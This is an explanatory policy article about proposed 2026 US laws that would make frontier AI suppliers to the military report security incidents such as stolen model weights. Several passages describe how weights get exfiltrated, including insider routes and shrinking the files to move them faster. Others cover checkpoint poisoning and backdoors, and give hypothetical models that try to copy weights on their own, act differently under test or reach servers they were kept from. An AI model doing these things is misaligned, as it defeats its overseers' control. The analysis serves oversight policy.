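# Incident-reporting duties for frontier AI developers supplying the US military: what counts as a reportable AI security incident

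## How the US military buys frontier AI, and what its suppliers must already report

The US Department of Defense gets its most capable AI models from a small number of private companies. These frontier AI models, general-purpose systems at the leading edge of the field, consist largely of files that the companies create, store and keep changing. If an intruder copies the files, or a model starts to behave in ways its maker did not intend, the company will probably know well before the Department does. Two Senate bills (S. 4656 and S. 5601) and section 1501 of a House subcommittee text for the annual defense bill, H.R. 8800, all proposed in 2026, would require these suppliers to report such events. Defense contractors must already report cyber incidents, so the case for a new duty depends on how much of frontier AI the existing duty covers.

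A September 2025 executive order gave the Department of Defense a secondary name, "Department of War" (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The bills use the older name.

### What a supplier holds

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies those files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission, monitoring or usage limits.

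Training a large model takes a long time, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. If a training run fails, they go back to an earlier checkpoint. They may also start a new model from one. A developer therefore holds many copies of its most valuable files at various stages of completion, and tampering with one can carry over into whatever the developer later builds on it.

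Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as maintenance records for a particular aircraft. It changes the model's weights and so produces a new set of files. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's request to set the model's role, its rules and the tools it may use. It does not change the weights, and an operator can rewrite it in seconds.

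Retrieval data also affects a model's answers without changing its weights. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model answers from those passages, so someone who can edit the collection can change the answers.

These parts are often stored in different places. The weights may be on the developer's commercial computing cluster, the system prompt with a contractor that builds the military application, and the retrieval data on the Department's network. A reporting rule that applies to one kind of computer will cover only some of them.

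### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the Department may spend, and a company may receive far less. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts for prototypes. Soon after the awards, the Department revealed plans for GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

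The next round of agreements, which the Department announced on May 1, 2026, covered classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first release named seven, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined later that day. Three of the four companies from 2025 are on the list, counting xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The models are meant for Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Department's labels for classified network environments, according to the same letter. The companies agreed to deployment "for lawful operational use," a phrase from the Pentagon's release quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

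The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI and Google train frontier models, others are better known for cloud services or chips, and Reflection is a newer startup that NVIDIA backs. A company that hosts someone else's model may see an intrusion on its servers but know nothing about what happened during training, while the developer may know about the training but not the intrusion.

Anthropic is the only 2025 awardee missing from the 2026 list. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses," and that the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, with a formal determination on March 3, 2026. Such a designation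 lets the Department bar a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic fought each designation in a different court. In August, a federal court in California threw out the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defense procurement statute, as invalid and as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. At the end of September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) covers both rulings. The appeals ruling does not shut Anthropic out of the whole federal government, according to *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 (Morse,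 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On November 18, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Part of the appeals court's reasoning also matters for incident reporting. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Every developer that trains the model it supplies has some similar control over it, which the Department's standing reporting rule barely addresses.

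### The duty already in force

The Department of Defense puts its security terms into contracts through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds military rules and standard clauses to the general federal purchasing regulation. Its incident-reporting clause is *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* explains that in February 2026 the Department moved the accompanying instructions for contracting officers from subpart 204.73 to section 240.370, but kept the clause's number and duties. The Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July revision of those instructions, repeats the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

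The duty runs through a chain of definitions:

- Covered defense information is unclassified information that law or government policy requires people to safeguard. In addition, either the Department must have marked or identified it in the contract and provided it, or the contractor must have collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored it in support of the contract.
- A covered contractor information system is an unclassified system, run by or for a contractor, that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information.
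- A cyber incident consists of "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that result in a compromise, or in an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or the information in it.
- A compromise is a disclosure of information to unauthorized persons. It is also a violation of a system's security policy in which unauthorized disclosure, modification, destruction, loss or copying may have occurred, whether or not anyone intended it.

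The words "may have occurred" mean that a contractor cannot delay reporting until it has proof that a file was taken. It must report any cyber incident that affects a covered system, the covered information on it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. Such support is transport or logistics essential to the armed forces in a contingency operation.

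Suppose a subcontractor finds a stranger's login on a server full of marked engineering drawings. It has 72 hours from discovery to report to the Department through an online portal, which requires a Department-approved digital certificate. The clause does not define "discovery." The subcontractor must work out which computers, servers, accounts and data the intruder compromised, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. It must send any malicious software it isolates to the Department's Cyber Crime Center. It must also preserve images of the affected systems and the relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after filing the report, and give the Department access for forensic analysis on request.

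The prime contractor must copy the clause into every subcontract that involves covered defense information or operationally critical support, including subcontracts for commercial products and services. The subcontractor therefore reports directly to the Department and gives the company that hired it only the incident's report number. Under the July instructions, contracting officers must not treat a report, by itself, as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate.

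This system is in regular use. The Federal Register's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing* estimates 1,971 respondents and 16,223 responses a year, at an average of 0.42 hours each. These figures measure paperwork for a group of requirements that includes cloud computing, so they do not count incidents. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that a pending rule would extend the 72-hour period to sensitive data at most other federal agencies.

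### Where the clause stops short of frontier AI

Clause 252.204-7012 would not require a developer to report the theft of a model's complete weights from a commercial computing cluster, even if the Department relies on that model. The developer trains its general model for all its customers on machines that need never receive Department data, so the cluster is not a covered system. The weights are also hard to fit into the definition of covered defense information. The developer did not create them in support of the contract, and the nearest category, controlled technical information, requires a military or space application and existing controls on access.

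Fine-tuning can change that answer. If the developer has trained a version of the model on marked Department data to perform the contract, that version's files may well be covered defense information, which would make the system holding them a covered system. The answer also changes if the intruder reached the weights through a covered system, although the review that follows is mainly a search for compromised defense information. Even for ordinary documents, it can be unclear what is covered. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer has acknowledged complaints about "inconsistent" marking of controlled information, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*.

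The clause also does not cover classified networks, because a covered system is by definition unclassified. Classified work in industry comes under the National Industrial Security Program, whose requirements the July instructions do not change. A model supplied under the May 2026 agreements could therefore fall outside the clause both on the developer's commercial cluster, which holds no defense information, and on the military network, which is classified.

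The clause can apply indirectly to an AI company that has no defense contract. A contractor that uses an outside cloud provider to store, process or transmit covered defense information must ensure that the provider complies with the same reporting, preservation and forensic-access terms. A company hosting a model that takes in marked documents, as prompts or as retrieval data, seems to be such a provider. But the clause protects only those documents and the systems that handle them, not the developer's other clusters.

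The definition of a cyber incident does not mention an attacker, so it may cover some cases in which a model misbehaves with no intruder involved. Read literally, "actions taken through the use of computer networks" could include the actions of an AI agent, meaning a model that operates software on its own. If an agent on a covered system copied marked files to somewhere they did not belong, the contractor would have good reason to report it. But much worrying behavior leaves systems and data intact. A model may act differently when it detects a test. It may also lean toward escalation when it advises on a military crisis under time pressure, a tendency that Vincent says research has suggested. Neither behavior involves the disclosure, alteration or loss of information. Reading "potentially adverse effect" to include a bad answer would make almost every software error reportable, which is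 a strong reason to doubt that reading.

The clause also has to be in the contract. Under the Department of Defense's July instructions, contracting officers must include it when they buy commercial products and services, except in contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. These are goods sold in quantity on the open market that the government buys without modification. Standard software licenses might qualify, but a model that its developer has adapted for military use would not. Hosted access is debatable because it looks more like a service than an item.

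Congress allows the Department to fund prototypes through "other transactions," agreements that fall outside the procurement rules and to which the DFARS does not automatically apply. A company that signs one has the clause's duties only if the agreement includes them. Bowden describes the 2025 awards as prototype contracts, which suggests that they may be other transactions but does not settle their legal form. The Department calls the May 2026 deals "agreements," which is even less specific. Individual companies may have accepted reporting terms stricter than the clause, or none.

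### Sections 1512 and 1513

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, Congress has already told the Department to write AI-specific security rules. Each year the House and the Senate pass their own versions of an NDAA, which their armed services committees draft. Negotiators merge the two into one text, which both chambers must pass and the President must sign. Some provisions are dropped during this process. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier version of the 2026 act contained a rule on exports of advanced chips that the final one lacks.

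Section 1512 applies to the Department itself. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days from December 18, 2025 to develop and implement a Department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats specific to AI systems, including model tampering, supply chain attacks, model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads). The Secretary also had to review current practice and report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026, with any request for further powers. The enacted text does not require incident reporting, although WilmerHale attributes such a requirement to this section.

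Section 1513 applies to contractors and addresses the gaps in clause 252.204-7012 much more directly. It requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the Department acquires. The definition of covered AI expressly includes source code and model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026). The section covers companies that enter "contracts or agreements" to develop, deploy, store or host such AI, which could include deals outside ordinary procurement. The framework must also include incident reporting procedures, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), which bases its reading on the text the House passed. So there is already a statutory basis for a duty to report the theft of weights. But Congress has not itself defined the incidents to report, and the section sets no deadline for putting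 the framework into effect. It required only a plan with milestones and a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026.

That was also the deadline for the section 1512 policy. Both dates have passed, as has the August date for the report, but this does not show that the Department met them. It is easier to establish the state of the two channels through which section 1513 is supposed to bind contractors. One is the DFARS, where section 240.370, as the Department reissued it in July 2026, still ties the reporting duty to covered defense information and does not mention AI or model weights in its definitions.

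The other channel is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which defense contractors show that they meet security standards. In July the Department suspended the program's second phase, which would have brought in outside assessors in November, and set up a task force to review the whole program. Harper reports that by September officials had more than 1,100 industry responses to review, totaling over 10,000 pages. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal year 2020 NDAA and, according to Crowell & Moring, did not become final until the autumn of 2025. If section 1513 takes about as long, contractors will not see a reporting clause for AI until the early 2030s.

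## The bills, whom they cover and how they define an incident

Congress could impose a reporting duty much sooner by writing it directly into law. S. 4656 would require a reporting clause in any military AI contract signed 30 days or more after enactment, and would allow 90 days to add the clause to older contracts. Three other texts from 2026 partly overlap with it. S. 5601 would also require suppliers to report incidents. Section 1501 of the House subcommittee text would set up a reporting program within the Department of Defense, and an amendment by Representative Ronny Jackson would only give suppliers advice. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

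### From the first draft to the December negotiations

The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation drafted section 1501 of the annual defense bill, in a draft dated May 21, 2026. According to the official summary in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the section would amend title 10 of the US Code, the standing law on the armed forces, to create a program to report, track, analyze and remediate AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft's sections 1512 and 1513 are different from the 2025 provisions with the same numbers. The new section 1512 would help the Department put AI models on its platforms faster, and the new section 1513 would update its policy on autonomous weapons.

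Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on June 2, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. One section covers incident reporting. Others would forbid the Department to use AI to select nuclear targets, ban autonomous weapons outside a list of exceptions, and restrict the use of AI to track or profile Americans inside the United States. The Department would also need a senior official's written approval before using AI to support lethal targeting. Two of these limits cover uses close to those Anthropic and the Department fell out over, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A senator who wants incident reports but no new limits on military use therefore has a reason to oppose the bill as it stands.

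The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Two weeks later Jackson, a Texas Republican, had an amendment on insider threats ready for the House floor. Insider threats are employees and other trusted people who spy, steal or sabotage. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue guidance for AI contractors. The guidance would have to identify the roles and systems that need stronger security, and cover staff vetting, access controls and monitoring. The Secretary would also have to assess the risks and update the guidance within a year, and report to Congress by July 1, 2028.

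Jackson's amendment expressly makes the guidance voluntary for companies, and it imposes no duty to report incidents. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* does not list it among the bill's technology provisions, but that list is short.

The House passed the defense bill on July 22 with the AI incident and vulnerability program still in it, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk reports the vote as 219 to 206, while Güngör (2026), in *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill*, reports 216 to 212, with a party breakdown of the yes votes that adds up to 216. On either count, six Democrats voted for the bill.

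The Senate's version, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists as S. 4784, did not get that far. A motion to begin debate failed on July 14 with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats raised two objections unrelated to AI, the military action against Iran and the size of the bill.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, then joined Gillibrand to introduce S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29. This bill also went to the Armed Services Committee. The Vanguard USA (2026) notes that its notification system grew out of S. 4656. In effect, the bill combines Gillibrand's reporting duty with voluntary guidance on insider threats and a report to Congress, much like those in Jackson's amendment. Neither The Vanguard USA nor Vincent mentions any of the limits on military use that make S. 4656 contentious.

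Banks explained his reasons in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, on October 7. He warned that a malicious insider could reveal how the military uses AI, steal model weights, or plant a backdoor, a hidden function that someone can later trigger. He cited a former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage to benefit businesses based in China. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* notes that the letter did not identify a new case at any company with a military AI agreement. Banks asked the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the developers have, which assets they consider most sensitive, and how they control employees' access. S. 5601 would make much of that request a legal duty.

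Staff of the two armed services committees began merging the House bill with the Senate committee's version in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a package that would keep the government open after December 11 and might also carry the defense bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, quotes him as hoping to have text out that weekend. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) describes the defense bill as in the final stages of negotiation. So at that point the negotiators had not published a compromise, and section 1501 could still be changed or dropped.

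Legal 500 considered a final defense bill likely, but expected that negotiators would first have to remove or change the more partisan House provisions. Its list of major disputes includes total spending, Iran, repair rights, share buybacks and foreign shipbuilding, but not AI incident reporting. The lack of a major dispute improves section 1501's chances, though negotiators can also drop an obscure provision without much protest.

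The two Senate bills probably also need to be attached to the defense bill to pass. Legal 500 expects the defense bill to carry defense technology provisions that could not pass on their own. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Gillibrand.

### Which companies each text covers

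S. 4656 defines its reach in three steps:

- A covered contract is a contract, order "or other agreement" to develop, train, fine-tune, evaluate, host, integrate or provide AI for the Department's use.
- A covered contractor is a company or other entity that develops or provides a frontier AI model to the Department under a covered contract.
- A frontier AI model is a general-purpose, foundation or other large-scale model that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security. The grounds are its scale, its capability, its operational use or its potential for misuse.

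S. 4656 would cover the prototype deals called other transactions as well as ordinary contracts, because its definition includes the words "other agreement". It may also cover a deal between two companies, since the definition does not require the Department to be a party. But clause 252.204-7012 requires a prime contractor to copy the clause into its subcontracts, and the bill has no similar rule. A developer that sells only through another company could therefore fairly argue that it never agreed to report anything.

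The reporting duty applies only to models the Secretary designates. Before designating a model, the Secretary must consult the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and, "as appropriate," the Secretary of Commerce. The definitions and the reporting section set no deadline for designating models, although the Secretary has 90 days to issue guidance on how to report. A Secretary who did not want the reports could issue the guidance on time and put the clause into every contract, yet leave it with no effect by designating no models.

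There is a good argument for leaving the choice to the Secretary. A threshold in computing power or dollars can go out of date as models become cheaper to train, while the Secretary can designate even a small or inexpensive model because of what the military uses it for. But companies have reason to worry about that much discretion, because in August a federal court found that Secretary Hegseth had used a different designation power to retaliate against Anthropic.

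S. 5601 instead determines coverage by contract value and research spending, not by the Secretary's opinion of a particular model. According to The Vanguard USA, a company must hold or seek Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. The company and its affiliates must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract. A company that spent less still qualifies if it uses a model developed or controlled by one that did meet that threshold.

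Two invented companies show how the bills would differ in practice. Larkspur trains its own general-purpose models and has spent $3 billion on AI research in three years. It sells the Department direct access to its best model under a single agreement worth $40 million. Harrow Systems has $250 million in Department contracts for software that plans aircraft repairs. It has spent $60 million on AI research, and its software runs on a model it licenses from Larkspur.

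Under S. 4656, Larkspur must report if the Secretary designates its model. Whether Harrow must also report depends on whether it "provides" the model. If Harrow installs a copy on the Department's machines, it seems to provide the model. If its software only sends questions to Larkspur's servers and relays the answers, Harrow could argue that it provides repair software rather than the model. If the Secretary designates nothing, neither company has to report.

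Under S. 5601 the result is almost the reverse. The bill covers Harrow because its contracts exceed $100 million and its model comes from a company that spent more than $1 billion. It doesn't cover Larkspur, which holds the weights a spy would want, because Larkspur's own agreement is too small. Harrow would have to report incidents affecting a model whose weights it may never have held, and could pass on only what Larkspur chose to tell it.

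Small changes could alter whether each company is covered. If Larkspur bids for another $60 million of AI work, its total reaches $100 million and S. 5601 applies, because the reported test includes contracts that a company seeks. If Harrow switches to a model from a developer that has spent only $200 million, it is no longer covered, even though it does the same work for the same customer. A cheaper model may still be capable, and an adversary could do just as much damage by tampering with it.

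It is also unclear how the $100 million threshold applies to the 2025 awards, each of which had a ceiling of $200 million. If the threshold counts ceilings, all four companies met it on the day of the award. If it counts money the Department has committed or paid, a company might not meet it until long after its model is in use.

Jackson's definition is the broadest, covering any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI systems for the Department and has access to AI systems, models, development infrastructure or related technical information. Larkspur and Harrow would both qualify, and so would a small firm that maintains an image classifier. This breadth puts little burden on companies while the guidance is voluntary, but a 72-hour reporting duty with the same definition would apply to hundreds of firms that have no frontier model to protect. None of these definitions covers a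 developer with no military business. Under a civilian bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would designate models regardless of whether their developers have defense contracts.

### Incidents in products the Department never bought

Once S. 4656 applies to a company, the company must report covered incidents relating to any AI model or system "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided by the contractor," whether or not the Department uses it. For Larkspur, this would include a consumer chatbot, a research prototype and a new model still in training. If someone stole the prototype's weights, Larkspur would have to report the theft.

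The Department has reasons to want such reports. A developer usually builds its next model with much the same staff, code and computers as the last one, so a thief who reaches the prototype may be close to the military version. An unreleased model may also be the company's most capable, and its loss would matter to national security regardless of the Department's contract. Clause 252.204-7012 would not normally cover such a loss.

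The word "hosted" extends the clause even further. Suppose a cloud company provides one designated frontier model to the Department and also rents computers to thousands of businesses that run their own models. Read literally, the clause would require the company to report an outsider's tampering with the training data of a retailer's product-recommendation model. The company may not be allowed to look at that data, and the Department would have little use for the report. The guidance on reporting could advise companies to leave such cases out, but that advice would be hard to reconcile with the statute's wording. One category of incident, supply-chain compromise, covers only compromises that could affect the model or system the Department receives. The drafters could have put the same limit on the other categories.

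Designating one model can therefore bring a company's whole catalog into the reporting duty, but that duty can also lapse. If the Department replaces Larkspur's designated model with a newer, more capable one that the Secretary has not yet designated, Larkspur no longer provides a frontier AI model as the bill defines it, and its duty ends. To prevent this, the Secretary would have to designate each major release or write the designation to cover later versions.

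### The standing file in S. 5601

S. 4656 would require a company to report incidents when they happen, and S. 5601 would add a standing file on each company's security. The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations requiring the file. A company would submit it with any bid, so the Department could read about the company's security before deciding whether to buy from it.

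According to The Vanguard USA, the file would describe the company's policies and measures for:

- vetting staff and reducing insider threats;
- controlling access;
- securing the supply chain;
- preventing theft of, or tampering with, models and their weights.

It would also list known or suspected material incidents, such as espionage, unauthorized access, theft, sabotage and manipulation. Vincent adds that companies would have to disclose who has access to the weights and to training. They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without a prompt or otherwise behaved in a "concerning" way.

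S. 5601 would require the company to certify at least once every 90 days that the file was still accurate and complete. This is the biggest difference in design between the two Senate bills. Under S. 4656, if the Department heard nothing from a supplier for a year, it could not tell whether the supplier had had no incidents or had failed to notice an intruder. S. 5601 would have required someone at the company to confirm the file at least four times in that year. An executive who must sign a statement that the list of incidents is complete has a reason to check with the security team.

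The file also has drawbacks. Access lists and security measures change constantly at a company training new models, so the 90-day check would mean regular work even when nothing had gone wrong. The Department would also hold descriptions of how its largest AI suppliers protect their weights, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

Published accounts differ on the bill's deadlines for reporting incidents. The Vanguard USA reports that contractors would have 72 hours to notify the Department of anything that presents an acute national security risk, and that the Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. In Vincent's account, the 72-hour deadline applies to national security incidents such as the theft of weights, and contractors have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior. The two accounts may describe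 different parts of one system, since S. 4656, on which the bill is modeled, sets a seven-day limit both for some contractor reports and for the Secretary's notice to Congress.

### The seven categories in S. 4656

The reporting duty in S. 4656 depends on the term "covered incident," which the bill defines in seven categories:

- **(A)** Theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including attempts by a model itself.
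- **(B)** Attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive AI information, systems or intellectual property.
- **(C)** A supply-chain compromise that could reasonably affect the model or system provided to the Department.
- **(D)** Poisoning or unauthorized alteration of training data, checkpoints, system prompts, safety filters or similar parts.
- **(E)** Discovery of a material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls.
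- **(F)** Materially concerning model behavior that the company has not already disclosed to the Department.
- **(G)** Any other incident of which the Secretary decides the Department needs timely notice.

The definition of "incident" is unusually wide. Category E could require a company to report a weakness that an engineer had found but nobody had used. Category F could require it to report a test showing that a new model had become much better at cyberattacks, even if the model had done no damage. Category G lets the Secretary add to the list without new legislation.

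### What section 1501 treats as an incident

The House text instead uses the term "covered AI incident" for an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, breaks approved limits or degrades a mission. The program also deals with "covered AI vulnerabilities." In ordinary security usage, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit or that could lead to a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The House Armed Services Committee's summary places both in the development, testing, procurement, fielding or operation of AI systems "within the Department of Defense" and does not mention a duty on contractors.

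The House definition includes near misses, so an event can count even if it harms nobody. Suppose an AI agent that manages supplies orders the wrong fuel for a squadron, and a sergeant cancels the order before the truck leaves. The event would count because the agent nearly caused harm. Aviation regulators also collect reports of close calls, because these happen far more often than crashes and can reveal the same faults. S. 4656 also covers some events that cause no harm, but mostly of another kind, such as a failed attempt to steal model weights.

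The House definition of an incident starts from what an AI system did, while categories A to E of S. 4656 deal mainly with what someone did, or could do, to the model and the systems around it. If an intruder copies Larkspur's weights from its commercial cluster, the theft clearly falls within category A of S. 4656. It may not be a covered AI incident under the House definition, because the model has not harmed anyone, broken a limit or degraded a mission.

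The theft could fall under section 1501 in two ways, but the case for each is weak. First, an adversary could study the stolen copy, learn how to fool the military's version and so degrade a mission. But that might happen a year later, and the Department might never connect the failure with the theft. Second, the weakness that let the intruder in could count as a vulnerability, but only if Larkspur's commercial cluster counts as part of AI development within the Department. Even then, the report would be about a faulty access control, with the loss of the weights included only as background.

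Category D can cover poisoning earlier than the House definition of an incident does. If someone alters a checkpoint in March and the finished model gives dangerous advice in October, category D covers the alteration as soon as the company discovers it. The House definition does not clearly apply until the model misbehaves. A report in March could keep the altered model out of service, but one in October could only help the Department work out what went wrong.

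The House text covers ordinary failures better than S. 4656 does. A model that misreads a satellite image and sends a patrol to the wrong valley has degraded a mission, even though nobody attacked it. Under S. 4656, only category F is likely to fit, and a single bad reading would probably not amount to materially concerning behavior. The two texts overlap most when a model acts without authorization. An agent that gave itself access to a system it was supposed to leave alone would probably have broken an approved limit under section 1501, and its action would also fall under category F. If the system held model weights, category A would apply as well.

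The definitions also cover incidents that different parties are able to detect. A military unit can see that its AI system nearly ordered the wrong fuel, an error the developer may never hear about. The developer may detect that someone copied the model's weights from a commercial cluster, which the unit has no way of knowing. If Congress enacts section 1501 and neither Senate bill, the Department could learn a good deal about how its own AI fails, but a developer that lost a complete set of weights would still have no clear duty to report the loss.

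## Theft of model weights and foreign attempts to obtain them

Category A of S. 4656 would create such a duty. Category B would add a duty to report foreign adversaries' attempts to obtain almost anything sensitive about an AI model. Under either category, a company would have 72 hours from discovery to file an initial report. A summary from Senator Gillibrand's office describes the events subject to this deadline as "security incidents (theft of model weights)," but the bill goes well beyond completed thefts, and a company could have to report to the Department even if it had lost nothing.

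### How a company loses its weights

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the company can go on serving customers with no sign of trouble in the service itself. The evidence is mostly in records of who opened the files, from which machine, and how much data then left the network.

The size of the files makes a theft easier to spot. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 22 hours to send it, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take a little over nine days but would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary traffic. The thief could also halve the time by first rounding the weights to half a byte each, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

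An outside intruder often starts with something small, such as an employee's password or an unpatched server, and works toward the machines that hold the weights. The intruder may leave traces such as logins from unfamiliar addresses, new accounts and unusual reads from storage. These traces help only if the company keeps its logs long enough and stores them where the intruder can't delete them.

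An insider can skip most of those steps. A research engineer may open checkpoints every day, so a theft can look just like normal work in the access logs. An upload to a personal account or an undisclosed job with another company may give the engineer away. Investigators then have to review months of records that looked innocent at the time.

Weights can also be stolen from the computers that run the model. A computer has to load the weights into memory to use them, and a person with full control of that computer may be able to copy them. If Larkspur, the invented model developer, rents its servers from a cloud company and an intruder takes them over, the cloud company has most of the evidence, and Larkspur may learn of the theft only when the cloud company reports it. On a classified military network, the Department may have the evidence. S. 4656 would require the Secretary to notify Congress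 of a covered incident that the Department discovers, but its reporting section would not require the Department to tell Larkspur.

Section 6601 of the fiscal year 2026 defense act requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* describes a proposal for the center to write a similar guide, including ways to protect weights and counter insider threats. Good guidance could help a company prevent or detect a theft, but it would not require the company to report one.

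### What category A covers

In the U.S. Senate text of S. 4656, category A begins with "theft, unauthorized access, unauthorized acquisition, or exfiltration of model weights." The terms overlap, but they are not interchangeable:

- Theft is the taking of weights by someone with no right to them.
- Unauthorized access does not require a copy. An intruder who opened the files and left without them would qualify.
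- Unauthorized acquisition can cover a person who never broke in, such as a buyer who gets the weights from a former employee. It can also cover a customer to whom the company sends the wrong file by mistake.
- Exfiltration is the movement of data out of a network, whether or not the company can tell who received it.

None of these terms requires a foreign connection or harm to the Department. A student copying the weights out of curiosity would trigger the same 72-hour deadline as a foreign intelligence service stealing them.

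The bill does not define "model weights." A checkpoint clearly counts, because it is a saved copy of the weights. It is less clear whether an adapter counts. An adapter is a small file of adjustments that some kinds of fine-tuning produce. It is of little use without the original model, but it may contain everything the model learned from military data. The bill also sets no minimum quantity, so stealing a tenth of the weights would still count as theft of model weights.

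Category A concerns access to the weights, which using a model does not normally provide. If a criminal steals a customer's password and queries Larkspur's model, category A does not apply because the weights stay on the server. It also does not apply when someone downloads weights that the developer has published, because the developer has authorized the download. If someone took the same files a week before their release, the developer would have to report it.

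Category A also explicitly includes cases in which a model "autonomously attempts" to exfiltrate weights, so the company would have to report an attempt even if its security controls stopped the model immediately. The weights need not be the model's own.

Tests could be hard to classify under category A. Suppose Larkspur wants to know whether a new model will try to copy itself. It puts the model in a closed environment with a folder of dummy files that look like weights, and the model tries to send them to an outside address. Category A probably does not apply, because no actual weights were involved. It probably would apply if the tester had used a real checkpoint, even though the model's behavior, which is what the Department would want to know about, was the same. Category F, on concerning model behavior, might cover both cases.

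The provision on models extends to attempts to gain unauthorized access to "systems containing such model weights." It applies if the system holds weights, even if the model was trying to get something else. If a coding agent looking for a faster way to run its tests tries to get into a server its operators have placed off limits, Larkspur would have to check whether that server held weights. At a company that keeps copies of its weights in many places, such a server may often hold them.

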